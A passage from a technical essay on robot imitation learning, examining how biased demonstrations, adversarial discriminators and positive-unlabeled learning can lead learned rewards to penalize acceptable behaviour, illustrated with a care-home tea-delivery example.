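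Novices who operate robots remotely have trouble judging depth and working with misaligned camera views. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* links these difficulties to botched grasps and repeated small corrections. *The Missing Touch* (2026) reports that operators produce more consistent demonstrations when they can feel where the robot's fingers touch an object. Some of what looks like an operator's style may therefore come from the equipment.

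Instructions also narrow the data. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), researchers asked eight participants to keep a cable in continuous contact with its fixtures while wrapping it. This was a sensible guideline for safety and consistency, but the data would lack any acceptable method that involves lifting the cable away from the fixtures.

Finally, engineers discard some of what they record. Chen and colleagues train a policy on all the demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task, and train a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They remove the demonstrations that look more like the failures. On a simulated task with a square peg, this removed 16% to 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture of demonstrations, and raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. On a real robot, it tended to remove demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above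 or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. People would have no reason to object to either technique, but this robot could not copy them reliably.

Gandhi and colleagues filter demonstrations during collection. Their system shows new operators five examples of the original operator's style, then rejects any demonstration in which more than 5% of the actions conflict with it. With this guidance, demonstrations from the four people in the egg experiment raised the policy's success rate to 85%. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the original operator's style is the right one. If that operator pours cereal before milk, the system will steer new operators to do the same.

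These filters work because a policy learns more easily from consistent examples. But the more carefully engineers prepare a data set for imitation, the less it may represent everything people would accept. Chen and colleagues note that their filter can reduce the range of situations the data cover, and recommend it for the final stage of training rather than earlier, when variety may help.

The effects of successive stages multiply. Suppose the care home's staff operate a robot remotely and choose B a fifth as often as A. If the controls spoil half of the B recordings, an engineer discards half of the rest, and all the A recordings are kept, B will appear at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one twentieth, of A's rate, even though no stage excluded B and nobody judged it unacceptable.

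### The argument from absence

People nevertheless often reason that if experts never did something, it must be wrong. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The demonstrators were able to perform the behavior and had occasion to.
2. If it had been acceptable, they would have chosen it reasonably often.
3. Each demonstration was a separate choice.
4. Nobody removed the behavior from the recordings.

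If all four are true, an acceptable behavior would probably appear in a large set of demonstrations, so a behavior's absence is evidence that it is unacceptable.

The strength of this evidence is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that a single demonstration would show the behavior if it were acceptable, and assume that experts never demonstrate unacceptable behavior. With n independent demonstrations, the behavior is certain to be absent if it is unacceptable, and absent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ if it is acceptable. Its absence therefore favors "unacceptable" by

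1 / (1 − q)ⁿ to 1.

If the behavior was impossible to perform or somebody deleted every instance of it, q is zero and the ratio is 1 to 1 however many demonstrations there are, so the behavior's absence carries no information.

If experts merely disfavor the behavior, q is small but positive. B makes up 20 of the supervisor's 270 demonstrations, so q is 0.074, and the absence of B from ten demonstrations would favor "unacceptable" by only 2.2 to 1. A care home that initially thought the table was ten times as likely to be acceptable as unacceptable would still think it nearly five times as likely. At the same q, the ratio would reach 1,000 to 1 after about 90 demonstrations, but only if each demonstration was a separate choice.

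### Strong sampling, weak sampling and repeated habits

Psychologists who study how people generalize from examples distinguish two ways the examples might arise. Under strong sampling, someone draws them at random from the category. Under weak sampling, they arise independently of the category, and the learner then finds out that they belong to it. Suppose a hiker gathers ten brown mushrooms without knowing which mushrooms are edible, and a laboratory confirms that all ten are. The learner gets no evidence about red mushrooms from this, because edibility didn't affect what the hiker picked. If an expert instead picks ten at random from all the edible mushrooms in the wood, and all ten are brown, the learner has reason to suspect that the red ones are inedible.

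Strong sampling leads to the size principle, which favors the smallest category that contains all the examples. If a category has m equally likely members, each draw has a probability of 1/m, and n independent draws have a probability of 1/mⁿ. A smaller category therefore makes the examples more probable, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Under weak sampling, every category that contains the examples makes them equally probable, so the size of the category doesn't matter.

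SCAR is a form of strong sampling because it treats the labeled examples as random draws from all the positives. Suppose the care home has ten demonstrations, all showing A, and wants to compare the rule "only A is acceptable" with the rule "both A and B are acceptable". How much the demonstrations support one rule over the other depends on how they were produced.

| How the ten demonstrations arose | Probability of ten A if both are acceptable | Odds in favor of "only A" |
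|---|---|---|
| Ten separate, even draws from the acceptable behaviors | 1/1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| One carer draws a style once and always repeats it | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| One carer repeats the last style 90% of the time and otherwise draws again | 0.32 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Five carers each draw a style once and use it twice | 1/32 | 32 to 1 |
| Ten carers make one delivery each, and each prefers A nine times in ten | 0.35 | 2.9 to 1 |

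If someone chose the examples without regard to which behaviors are acceptable, the odds are 1 to 1. This would happen if a training manual required carers to hand over the cup and its author had never considered what residents would accept.

For a habitual behavior, the effective sample size is the number of demonstrators, not the number of demonstrations. A carer with a fixed habit chooses between A and B once, when learning the job, and repeats that choice at every delivery. If both are acceptable, the carer has an even chance of choosing A; if only A is acceptable, the carer will choose A. Seeing only A therefore favors B being unacceptable by 2 to 1, whether the carer makes ten deliveries or ten thousand. If k such carers chose independently and all use A, the ratio is 2ᵏ to 1.

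Many large data sets contain few independent choices. Li and colleagues trained their policies on 300 demonstrations of each task, all from one person. Wiliński and colleagues used answers from GPT-5.1, so each of that model's fixed habits also counts as a single choice, however many answers show it. Even a large number of demonstrators may not choose independently. If twenty people learn from one operator's examples and a filter rejects everyone who departs from them, their agreement may reflect only that operator's choice.

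The effective sample size also differs between features of the same behavior. A carer who always hands over the cup may walk at a different speed each time, so ten deliveries could count as one choice of method but ten choices of speed. The shifts that Myers and colleagues observed suggest that recording one person in several places can also increase the effective sample size, at least for features that depend on posture.

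Independent demonstrators do not fully solve the problem if they share a preference. In the last row of the table, ten different carers make ten separate choices, but their agreement is weak evidence because each would probably have chosen A anyway. The strength of the evidence depends on both the number of independent choices and the probability of each choice, and demonstrations that all show A reveal neither.

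### How people and robots interpret an absence

People seem to consider how examples were sampled, but not reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people follow the size principle when they judge how widely a property applies. They followed it more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even with explicit strong sampling they did not follow it consistently. Demonstrators may therefore not expect a learner to treat a gap in their examples as a prohibition.

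Milli and Dragan examine what happens when a robot makes the wrong assumption about a demonstrator. In their example, a robot knows that it may use a pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it watches a person choose a route. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person is equally likely to use the pavement or the grass. A "pedagogic" person, who wants to teach the robot, will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

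Suppose the person uses the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal should favor "grass is forbidden" by 2 to 1, the same odds as for a single habitual carer. A robot that assumes the person is a teacher will conclude that grass is certainly forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person was literal and grass was equally likely beforehand to be allowed or forbidden, this second robot would be certain but wrong in a third of such cases.

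Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is never the less harmful one. Write U for the payoff that the person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. The proof rests on three comparisons:

- With a pedagogic person, a robot that expects a teacher does at least as well as one that expects a literal person, because its policy is the best response to a teacher.
- With a robot that expects a literal person, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching is an improvement tailored to that robot.
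- With a literal person, a robot that expects a literal person does at least as well as one that expects a teacher, because its policy is the best response to a literal person.

Together these give

U(teacher, expects teacher) ≥ U(teacher, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects teacher).

The worst combination is therefore a robot that expects to be taught and a person who is only doing the task.

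They also tested the robots on the routes of the 60 people in the colored-tile experiment. As the proof implies, the robot that expected a teacher did significantly worse with the "Do" group than the robot that expected a literal person did with the "Show" group. More surprisingly, the robot that expected a literal person did slightly better even with the "Show" group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

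One reason is that people who are trying to teach don't always behave as the teacher model predicts. That model described only 70.0% of the "Show" group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was better for 89.7% of the "Do" group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% of the teachers followed the teacher model, the robot that used that model fell to 90% accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. This explains only part of the result, and giving the robot a more accurate model of how people behave did not help. So an engineer who is unsure why people chose their demonstrations has some reason to prefer the weaker conclusion from an absence.

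### Constraints inferred from what experts avoid

Some methods are designed to treat a behavior's absence from the demonstrations as evidence that it is prohibited. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that engineers already know the task's reward, for example that shorter routes are better, and want to discover which situations or actions are forbidden. Their method searches for the prohibitions that would make the demonstrations most probable.

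One model of demonstrations assumes that experts are nearly optimal, so an allowed path ξ with reward R(ξ) has a probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)). For a set of constraints C, let Z(C) be the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over the paths that C permits. If C permits all N independent demonstrations, their joint probability is the product of their exp(R(ξ)) values divided by Z(C)ᴺ.

The rewards of the demonstrated paths do not depend on C, so the best constraints make Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything an expert did. If a constraint rules out paths with total probability p under the unconstrained model, it multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by 1/(1 − p)ᴺ. This is the formula for the argument from absence, with p in place of q. It is also the size principle, with each path weighted by how attractive it is to the expert.

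Without further limits, the calculation would always forbid every action in every situation where no expert took it. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, starting with the one that rules out the largest share of expected behavior, and stopping when another would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, this method correctly identified several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move led away from the goal, so experts would rarely have used it even if it were allowed, and its absence was only weak evidence of a ban.

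The method can also infer false constraints, which forbid behavior that is allowed. In the same simulation, these became more common with fewer demonstrations or a more permissive stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry then learned a reward from walks through an empty space and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on its floor. The method detected the obstacle but added three constraints where there was nothing to avoid.

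The assumption that demonstrations are independent, which *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes explicitly, is a more serious problem when demonstrators act from habit. Suppose the care home's model assigns A and B equal reward, and one carer hands over the cup ten times. The method would calculate that a ban on B makes the recordings 1,024 times as probable, but the true figure for a carer with a fixed habit is two.

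Absence is much stronger evidence of a prohibition when the missing behavior would have been more rewarding than what the expert did. Under the same model of a nearly optimal expert, suppose the expert passed up an option worth Δ points more than the one chosen. If that option was allowed, the probability of passing it up was 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). When Δ is 3, this probability is 4.7%, so a single choice favors a prohibition by 21 to 1. When Δ is 0, as with A and B, the ratio is 2 to 1. When Δ is −3, the expert had little reason to choose the option even if it was allowed, and the ratio is only 1.05 to 1.

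For instance, a shelf above the radiator might be closer than the table and save the carers 20 seconds on every delivery. If they all know about the shelf and want to finish quickly, but none of them ever uses it, it is reasonable to suspect that something is wrong with putting tea there. Saving time is a reason to use the shelf, so it would take a stronger reason to keep all of them away from it.

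*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a stricter version of this reasoning, which requires a limit on how far the expert can be from optimal. If a demonstrated delivery takes 60 seconds and the expert never takes more than 10% longer than the fastest permitted route, no permitted route can take less than about 54.5 seconds. A possible route of 40 seconds must therefore break some constraint. A route of 58 seconds might be acceptable, and the expert's failure to use it doesn't show otherwise.

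This reasoning depends on knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) notes that several earlier methods assume full knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards. The carers might avoid the shelf because reaching it hurts their backs, a problem that the engineers' reward omits and a robot would not have. The method would then forbid the robot from reaching for the shelf because of a human physical limitation.

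A learner can do without a known reward by treating only demonstrated behavior, and mixtures of it, as safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a worst-case approach under which a learner, restricted to what experts have shown, may perform very poorly on new tasks. The restriction may be justified as a precaution where a single mistake could be fatal, but the absence of a behavior from the demonstrations still does not show that it is dangerous.

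Recording experts in more varied circumstances gives them more reasons to show what they would otherwise leave out. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe that constraint learning typically forbids everything the expert did not do, and they counter this with demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. A carer who normally hands over the cup might set it on the table when the resident is knitting. If experts demonstrate only acceptable behavior, one such recording rules out a general ban on setting the cup on the table, however many times carers handed it over in earlier recordings.

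## How a learned reward comes to punish acceptable behavior

Suppose the care home buys new armchairs whose arms are too narrow to hold a cup. Handing over the cup (A) and setting it on the table (B) are still acceptable, but putting it on the chair arm (C) no longer is. The carers film new demonstrations, of which 95% show A and 5% show B. The robot's policy does A in 30% of its rollouts, B in 30% and C in 40%, so the class prior α, the share of acceptable rollouts, is 0.6.

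The acceptable rollouts are half A and half B. Under SCAR the demonstrations would be too, but they contain 1.9 times as much A as they would under SCAR and a tenth as much B.

### What the ordinary discriminator rewards

The best discriminator's score for A is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 0.76. For B it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14, and for C it is zero.

Besides −log(1 − D) and log D, engineers often use a third reward, log D − log(1 − D). This log ratio equals the logarithm of the ratio of a behavior's share of the demonstrations to its share of the rollouts.

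| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.43 | 0.15 | 0 |
| log D | −0.27 | −1.95 | −∞ |
| Log ratio | 1.15 | −1.79 | −∞ |

In practice, engineers cap the infinite values. All three formulas rank A first and C last, but A and B should have equal rewards. Under −log(1 − D), B's reward is only 11% of the way from C's to A's. B's reward is positive, but reinforcement learning favors actions whose reward is above the policy's current average, which is 0.3 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.47. B's reward is only 0.15, so training makes B less frequent.

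A reward formula that is better for copying experts can widen the gap between the rewards for A and B. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to propose formulas for turning the log ratio into a reward, and kept those that brought policies closest to the expert. The best one, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, outperformed GAIL's formula on two sets of benchmark tasks. It gives almost no reward when the log ratio is below about −1.8, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random behavior. B's log ratio is −1.79, so the formula would give B a reward of 0.004 and A a reward of 0.69. Random behavior can produce a log ratio this low, but so can a competent policy that does something acceptable much more often than the expert.

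### How the sign of the reward affects the length of an episode

Adding a constant to every reward can change what the robot learns, because a delivery takes many steps, each with its own reward, and the robot's actions determine when the episode (one run of the task) ends. The constant would make no difference if each delivery were a single choice. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the episode ends. An always-positive reward then encourages a policy to prolong the episode, and an always-negative one encourages it to finish quickly, whatever the expert did.

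In their example, an expert moves from a first position to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Another policy steps back from the second position to the first once before finishing. With the reward −log(1 − D) and the best discriminator for these two policies, each step to the second position gets 0.69, the step to the goal gets 1.10 and the step back gets nothing. If each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend this to endless loops and show that with a perfect discriminator, looping can bring more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, exceeds about 0.62; it is usually close to 1.

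The sign of the reward can also make a useless discriminator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action of a simulated hopping robot, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was 0.69 at every step and contained no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score because its task rewarded staying upright. The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, despite 600 human demonstrations.

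Always-negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Jena and colleagues tested a task in which opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. With log D as the reward, the policy settled on poor behavior because opening a wrong door also stopped the penalties. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks for detecting these biases, identical except that the reward for every step is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

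One remedy, from Kostrikov and colleagues, is to add an explicit "episode over" state to the demonstrations and rollouts, so that the discriminator learns a reward for finishing. Jena and colleagues instead recommend the log ratio, which can be positive or negative. But Chirra and colleagues found that the log ratio performed poorly on a set of simple video games, probably because most of its rewards were negative and policies ended their episodes early.

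These effects change what the robot does instead of B. Under −log(1 − D), ten steps of B earn a reward of 1.54, which is more than one step of A earns, so the robot could increase its reward by lingering at the table. Under the log ratio, a step of B earns −1.79 and ending the episode earns 0, so abandoning the delivery would score better than completing it by B. Learning a reward for the end of the episode can correct the incentive to linger or quit, but A would still score higher than B because that difference comes from the demonstrations.

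### PU learning with the correct class prior

PU learning is supposed to recognize that some rollouts are acceptable. Under SCAR, the amount of acceptable x among the rollouts is α f_labeled(x), where f_labeled is the density of the demonstrations. Dividing by the density of all rollouts gives the estimated probability that x is acceptable:

p̂(x) = α f_labeled(x)/f(x).

With the correct α of 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.95/0.30 = 1.9 for A and 0.6 × 0.05/0.30 = 0.1 for B. The estimate for A is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1, and the estimate for B implies that nine in ten good deliveries are unacceptable.

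The two errors are connected. PU learning has no labeled examples of unacceptable behavior, so it calculates the amount by subtraction, as f(x) − α f_labeled(x). This gives 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27 for A, 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 for B, and the full 0.40 for C. The total is 0.40, which is the correct share of unacceptable rollouts, but only because the impossible negative amount for A cancels the excess for B. Because the carers prefer A, almost all of B is counted as unacceptable even though it is acceptable.

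A probability can't exceed 1, so if α is correct and there are enough data to rule out chance, A's estimate shows that SCAR is false. But SCAR can also fail without pushing any estimate above 1. In general, p̂(x) is the true probability that x is acceptable, multiplied by the factor by which the demonstrations overrepresent or underrepresent acceptable x. A is certain to be acceptable, so any overrepresentation pushes its estimate above 1. If the carers instead favored a behavior that was acceptable half the time, its estimate would exceed 1 only if they overrepresented it by more than a factor of two.

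The non-negative version of the PU risk, which Xu and Denil use, can favor accepting B in this example. Suppose every mistake has a loss of 1, and compare a classifier that accepts only A with one that accepts both A and B. The first rejects 5% of the demonstrations, which adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to its risk. Its estimated negative part is 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27, so its total is −0.24. The second classifier's total is zero, so the first has the lower ordinary PU risk, even though it rejects every B. The non-negative version replaces −0.27 with zero, which raises the first classifier's risk to 0.03, while the second's stays at zero.

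This works because the correct α implies that 60% of the rollouts are acceptable. A accounts for only half of those, so the classifier also accepts B, which has the next strongest support in the demonstrations. If the doubtful C appeared in the demonstrations more often relative to the rollouts than B did, as in the supervisor's recordings, the classifier would accept C before B. The method also depends on α, which has to come from a source other than the demonstrations and rollouts.

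### Why the failure becomes silent when α is estimated

If α is unknown, it is natural to estimate it from the same data. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, explain that almost all methods estimate α as the largest value the data allow. Since α f_labeled(x) can't exceed f(x) anywhere, that value is the smallest ratio of f(x) to f_labeled(x). The ratio is 0.30/0.95 = 0.316 for A and 0.30/0.05 = 6 for B, so the estimate is 0.316.

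Smaller values would fit the data equally well, so most methods justify choosing the largest by assuming irreducibility. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines this as the condition that the distribution of negatives doesn't contain the distribution of positives as a component. Bekker and colleagues explain that such assumptions generally attribute missing labels, where possible, to infrequent labeling instead of a shortage of positives. So 0.316 is the estimate most favorable to the unlabeled rollouts, yet it is barely half the true value.

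| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Actually unacceptable | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Implied unacceptable, α = 0.6 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Implied unacceptable, α = 0.316 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.40 | 0.684 |
| Probability acceptable, α = 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Probability acceptable, α = 0.316 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | |

The estimated α gives A a 100% chance of being acceptable, B a 5% chance, and C no chance. The warning sign is gone, because every probability now lies between 0 and 1 and no quantity of unacceptable behavior is negative, but the estimate for B is even worse than before.

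This happens because the bias in the demonstrations lowers the estimate of α. The true α is 0.6, but the demonstrations overrepresent A by a factor of 1.9, so the estimate is 0.6/1.9. Dividing by 1.9 brings A's probability down to exactly 1, but it also reduces B's from 0.1 to 0.05.

Biased demonstrations also make the estimate of α too low, whereas the usual error is to overestimate it. Zhu and colleagues show that standard methods overestimate α when SCAR holds but irreducibility fails. Their proposed correction can only lower the estimate, so it cannot fix an underestimate.

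Ordinary checks on the classifier wouldn't expose the problem. A classifier that accepts only A accepts 95% of new demonstrations. With α at 0.316, its estimated error on the rollouts is 0.316 × 0.05, or 1.6%. Its true error is 30%, because it rejects every B. Collecting more demonstrations and rollouts would only make the estimates of 0.316 and 1.6% more precise.

The care home would see the same data if SCAR were true and 95% of the B deliveries were unacceptable, perhaps because most of the tables wobbled. In that case, 31.6% of the rollouts would be acceptable, and 5% of those would be B, as in the demonstrations. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the data, such as a resident's opinion of the tables.

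### A statistical test of SCAR

The test by Teisseyre and colleagues compares the labeled examples with a reconstructed set of all positives. It is designed for a single sample in which some positives are labeled, so the care home would first have to pool its demonstrations and rollouts. Pooling changes the class prior. With 100 demonstrations and 1,000 rollouts, 700 of the 1,100 examples are acceptable, so the prior becomes 0.64.

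The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, and sort the unlabeled examples by its score.
2. Use the class prior to calculate how many unlabeled examples are positive. Take that many from the top of the list and add them to the labeled examples to form the reconstructed set.
3. Measure how much the labeled examples differ from this set.
4. Give artificial labels to random members of the set, at the same average rate as the real labels, and measure how much the artificially labeled examples differ from the set. Repeat this 300 times.
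5. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the artificial differences are at least as large as the real one.

In the care home, C never appears in the demonstrations and ranks last, so the second step selects all 300 A rollouts and all 300 B rollouts. Adding the demonstrations gives 395 A and 305 B. In each repetition, about 100 of these 700 receive artificial labels, and roughly 44 of those would be B. The real demonstrations include only five B rollouts, so the test would easily reject SCAR.

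Teisseyre and colleagues compared four statistics for measuring differences between the two groups and recommend one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It adds up, across all features, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. In experiments on seven real data sets in which half of the positives, chosen completely at random, were labeled, tests using this statistic wrongly rejected SCAR at most 5% of the time on each data set. Another statistic, which assumes that the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, led to wrongly rejecting SCAR every time on a set of banknote measurements.

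The test was tried on data in which a positive's chance of being labeled depended on one feature. In the milder version, the chance was 73% for a positive one unit above zero on that feature and 27% for one a unit below. The recommended statistic detected this bias 24% of the time on a breast cancer data set, 41% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the banknote data. When the chances were 88% and 12%, it detected the bias at least 94% of the time on five data sets, but only 74% on the breast cancer data and 57% on CIFAR-10. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for SCAR when the data are images, as they often are in robotics.

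The test takes only a few seconds, but its result depends on α, as it did for the supervisor's recordings. Suppose the care home uses the estimate of 0.316 for its rollouts. The second step then selects only 316 of them, all 300 A and 16 of the B. Adding the demonstrations gives a reconstructed set of 395 A and 21 B. This set is 5% B, the same as the demonstrations, so the test detects no problem.

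Teisseyre and colleagues report that overestimating the class prior does more harm than underestimating it, because overestimating puts negatives into the reconstructed set and causes false alarms. They also argue that missing a real bias can be more serious than a false alarm, since methods for biased labels still work when the labels are unbiased. When the estimate of α comes from biased demonstrations, as it does here, underestimating it is more dangerous because doing so removes the examples that would have revealed the bias.

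He, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior*, test for SCAR without needing α. They construct several candidate sets of positives, each with a different limit on the proportion of false positives, run a SCAR test on each, and combine the results with a correction for multiple tests. They report that this reliably distinguishes SCAR from biased labeling on synthetic and real data. But the method can't work in every case without further assumptions, because the worlds with good tables and wobbly tables produce identical data. More generally, if everything in the demonstrations also appears in the rollouts with at least some fixed positive fraction of its frequency in the demonstrations, SCAR fits the data perfectly for some value of α.

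The care home could estimate α by asking someone to judge 100 randomly chosen rollouts. About 60 would be acceptable, which would be enough for the test to reject SCAR. But about 30 of those would be B deliveries, and with the reviewer's approval of them in hand, the care home would hardly need the test.

### What happens as training continues

The policy's rollouts change as it responds to the reward. If engineers train the discriminator once and freeze it, A always has the highest reward, so a policy that maximizes the reward will eventually stop doing B. In adversarial training, the discriminator keeps learning from new rollouts, and B's score rises as B becomes rarer. When B falls to 5% of the rollouts, D reaches 0.5 and the pressure to reduce B stops. If a small set of demonstrations happens to contain no B, the policy has no incentive to keep even that 5%.

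This process also removes the evidence of the mistake. Suppose that, late in training, the rollouts are 90% A, 5% B and 5% C. The true α is now 0.95, and the largest value consistent with the data is 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. PU learning estimates a 95% chance that B is acceptable, which is nearly right. The SCAR test would probably pass even with the true α, because B makes up about 5% of both the demonstrations and the acceptable rollouts. An engineer who examined only the final policy would find a nearly accurate classifier and no sign that the policy used to set the cup on the table six times as often.

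### Matching the expert or judging what is acceptable

A defender of adversarial imitation could reply that none of this is an error, because the method is only meant to make the policy behave like the expert. The carers do B 5% of the time, and training lowers the robot's rate from 30% to 5%. Researchers generally define the goal this way, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that GAIL's learned reward may not correspond to any true reward.

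Theory supports this modest view of the reward. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that even knowing the expert's policy completely doesn't determine the reward behind it. Carers who mostly hand over the cup might prefer A, or they might think A and B are equally good and do A from habit. The paper also shows that imitation doesn't require the original reward and that a shaping reward is enough. A shaping reward adds bonuses and penalties that cancel out over an episode, so it doesn't change how policies rank.

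On this view, a low D for B serves to make one particular policy do B less often, and doesn't measure whether setting a cup on a table is acceptable. If the policy did B in only 1% of its rollouts, D would be 0.83 and the reward would encourage B.

The reply succeeds when people want an exact copy of the expert. A hospital training a robot to reproduce one surgeon's technique might have good reason to want the surgeon's habits too. But when copies are inexact, the closer match can be the less acceptable policy. Suppose one policy does A 60% of the time and B 40%, and another does A 90%, B 5% and C 5%. The first never does anything unacceptable, while the second puts one cup in twenty on an arm too narrow to hold it. GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.097 for the first policy and 0.018 for the second, so it treats the second as much closer to the goal. The log-ratio reward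 corresponds to a different measure, under which any C at all puts a policy infinitely far from these demonstrations. That measure ranks the first policy higher but still penalizes it for doing B more than 5% of the time.

Xu and Denil cannot use the reply, because they want their classifier to distinguish success from failure, and by that standard a low score for B is wrong.

The reply also fails when engineers reuse a discriminator for another purpose. If they froze it and used it to compare other policies, for example, its score for B would depend on when training stopped, since D is 0.14 at the start and 0.5 once the policy matches the expert. By then A and B get the same score, so the discriminator can't distinguish between them. If engineers instead turned a low score into a constraint that forbids the behavior, a discriminator frozen at the start of training would forbid B even when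 the table is the only safe place for the cup.

A filter has a similar effect. In a second application of PU learning, Xu and Denil estimate where a reward model trained on human-rated situations makes reliable predictions. They use the rated situations as positives and the policy's experience as unlabeled data, then set the reward to zero wherever D is 0.5 or less. This protects against policies that exploit errors in the reward model. In one of their tasks, a robot arm had dropped an object but still earned a high predicted reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view.

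But if the rated situations are a biased sample of those where the reward model is reliable, the filter will also erase correct rewards. Suppose people had mostly rated deliveries by A, but the reward model had still learned to give B the full reward. The filter would change B's reward to zero with either the ordinary discriminator's score of 0.14 or the PU estimate of 0.05. Half of the robot's acceptable deliveries would then receive no reward, although the reward model had scored them correctly.

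## What experiments in imitation learning have shown

A discriminator can undervalue a successful rollout because engineers labeled it negative merely for coming from the policy, or because the demonstrations contain too little similar behavior. PU learning corrects the mislabeling but not the selection bias, because it still treats the demonstrations as a fair sample of acceptable behavior. Experiments on simulated robots and simple games, most of them from 2019 to 2023, provide good evidence that mislabeling does harm and that several remedies work. They provide much less evidence about selection bias because of how the researchers chose the demonstrations and scored the results.

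### How much harm mislabeled successes do

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, directly measured the harm from treating successful rollouts as negative examples. They used BabyAI, a set of grid-world games in which a program follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They compared GAIL with a version they call oracle filtering, which uses the game's true reward to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's negative examples. The policy never receives the true reward, so any improvement must come from removing those rollouts.

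Each full set contained as many demonstrations as behavioral cloning needed to solve the task, between 125,000 and 354,000. The table gives success rates in percent for the full sets and for sets 1/64 the size. The last column gives results for a method that pairs rollouts with false instructions, as a practical substitute for the oracle.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | Oracle filtering | False instructions |
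|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| | Full set | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| | Full set | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Put one object next to another | 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| | Full set | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Removing the mislabeled successes nearly doubled GAIL's success rate on the first task when demonstrations were scarce. Once the policy starts to succeed, the discriminator can tell its rollouts from the demonstrations only by idiosyncratic features of the demonstrations, so a successful rollout can score as low as a failed one.

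In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues recorded 100 human demonstrations of lifting a block with a simulated robot arm, with two irrelevant blocks also in view. The discriminator memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100. Its scores for those demonstrations approached 1, but it scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, classifying them as rollouts. When the researchers started the robot's training episodes from block layouts copied from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use the layout to identify the expert, and the policy did much better. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that a policy trained on such features may learn behavior that is meaningless for the task.

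This failure can occur without selection bias. The discriminator rejected new demonstrations that the researchers had collected for the same task, even though the original sample should have represented that behavior well.

But oracle filtering would correct some selection bias as well as mislabeling. In the care home with the narrow chair arms, it would remove A and B from the negatives and leave only C. The best discriminator would then give both A and B a score of 1, even though B makes up just 5% of the demonstrations. If no demonstration showed B, B would appear in neither training set, and its score would depend on how the network generalized.

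BabyAI's true reward accepts any route to the goal, so part of the gain in the table may come from protecting routes that the expert seldom took. Żołna and colleagues did not measure those routes separately. The filter also requires someone to know in advance which rollouts are acceptable, which is what the learned reward is supposed to determine.

### Removing the clues that identify the expert

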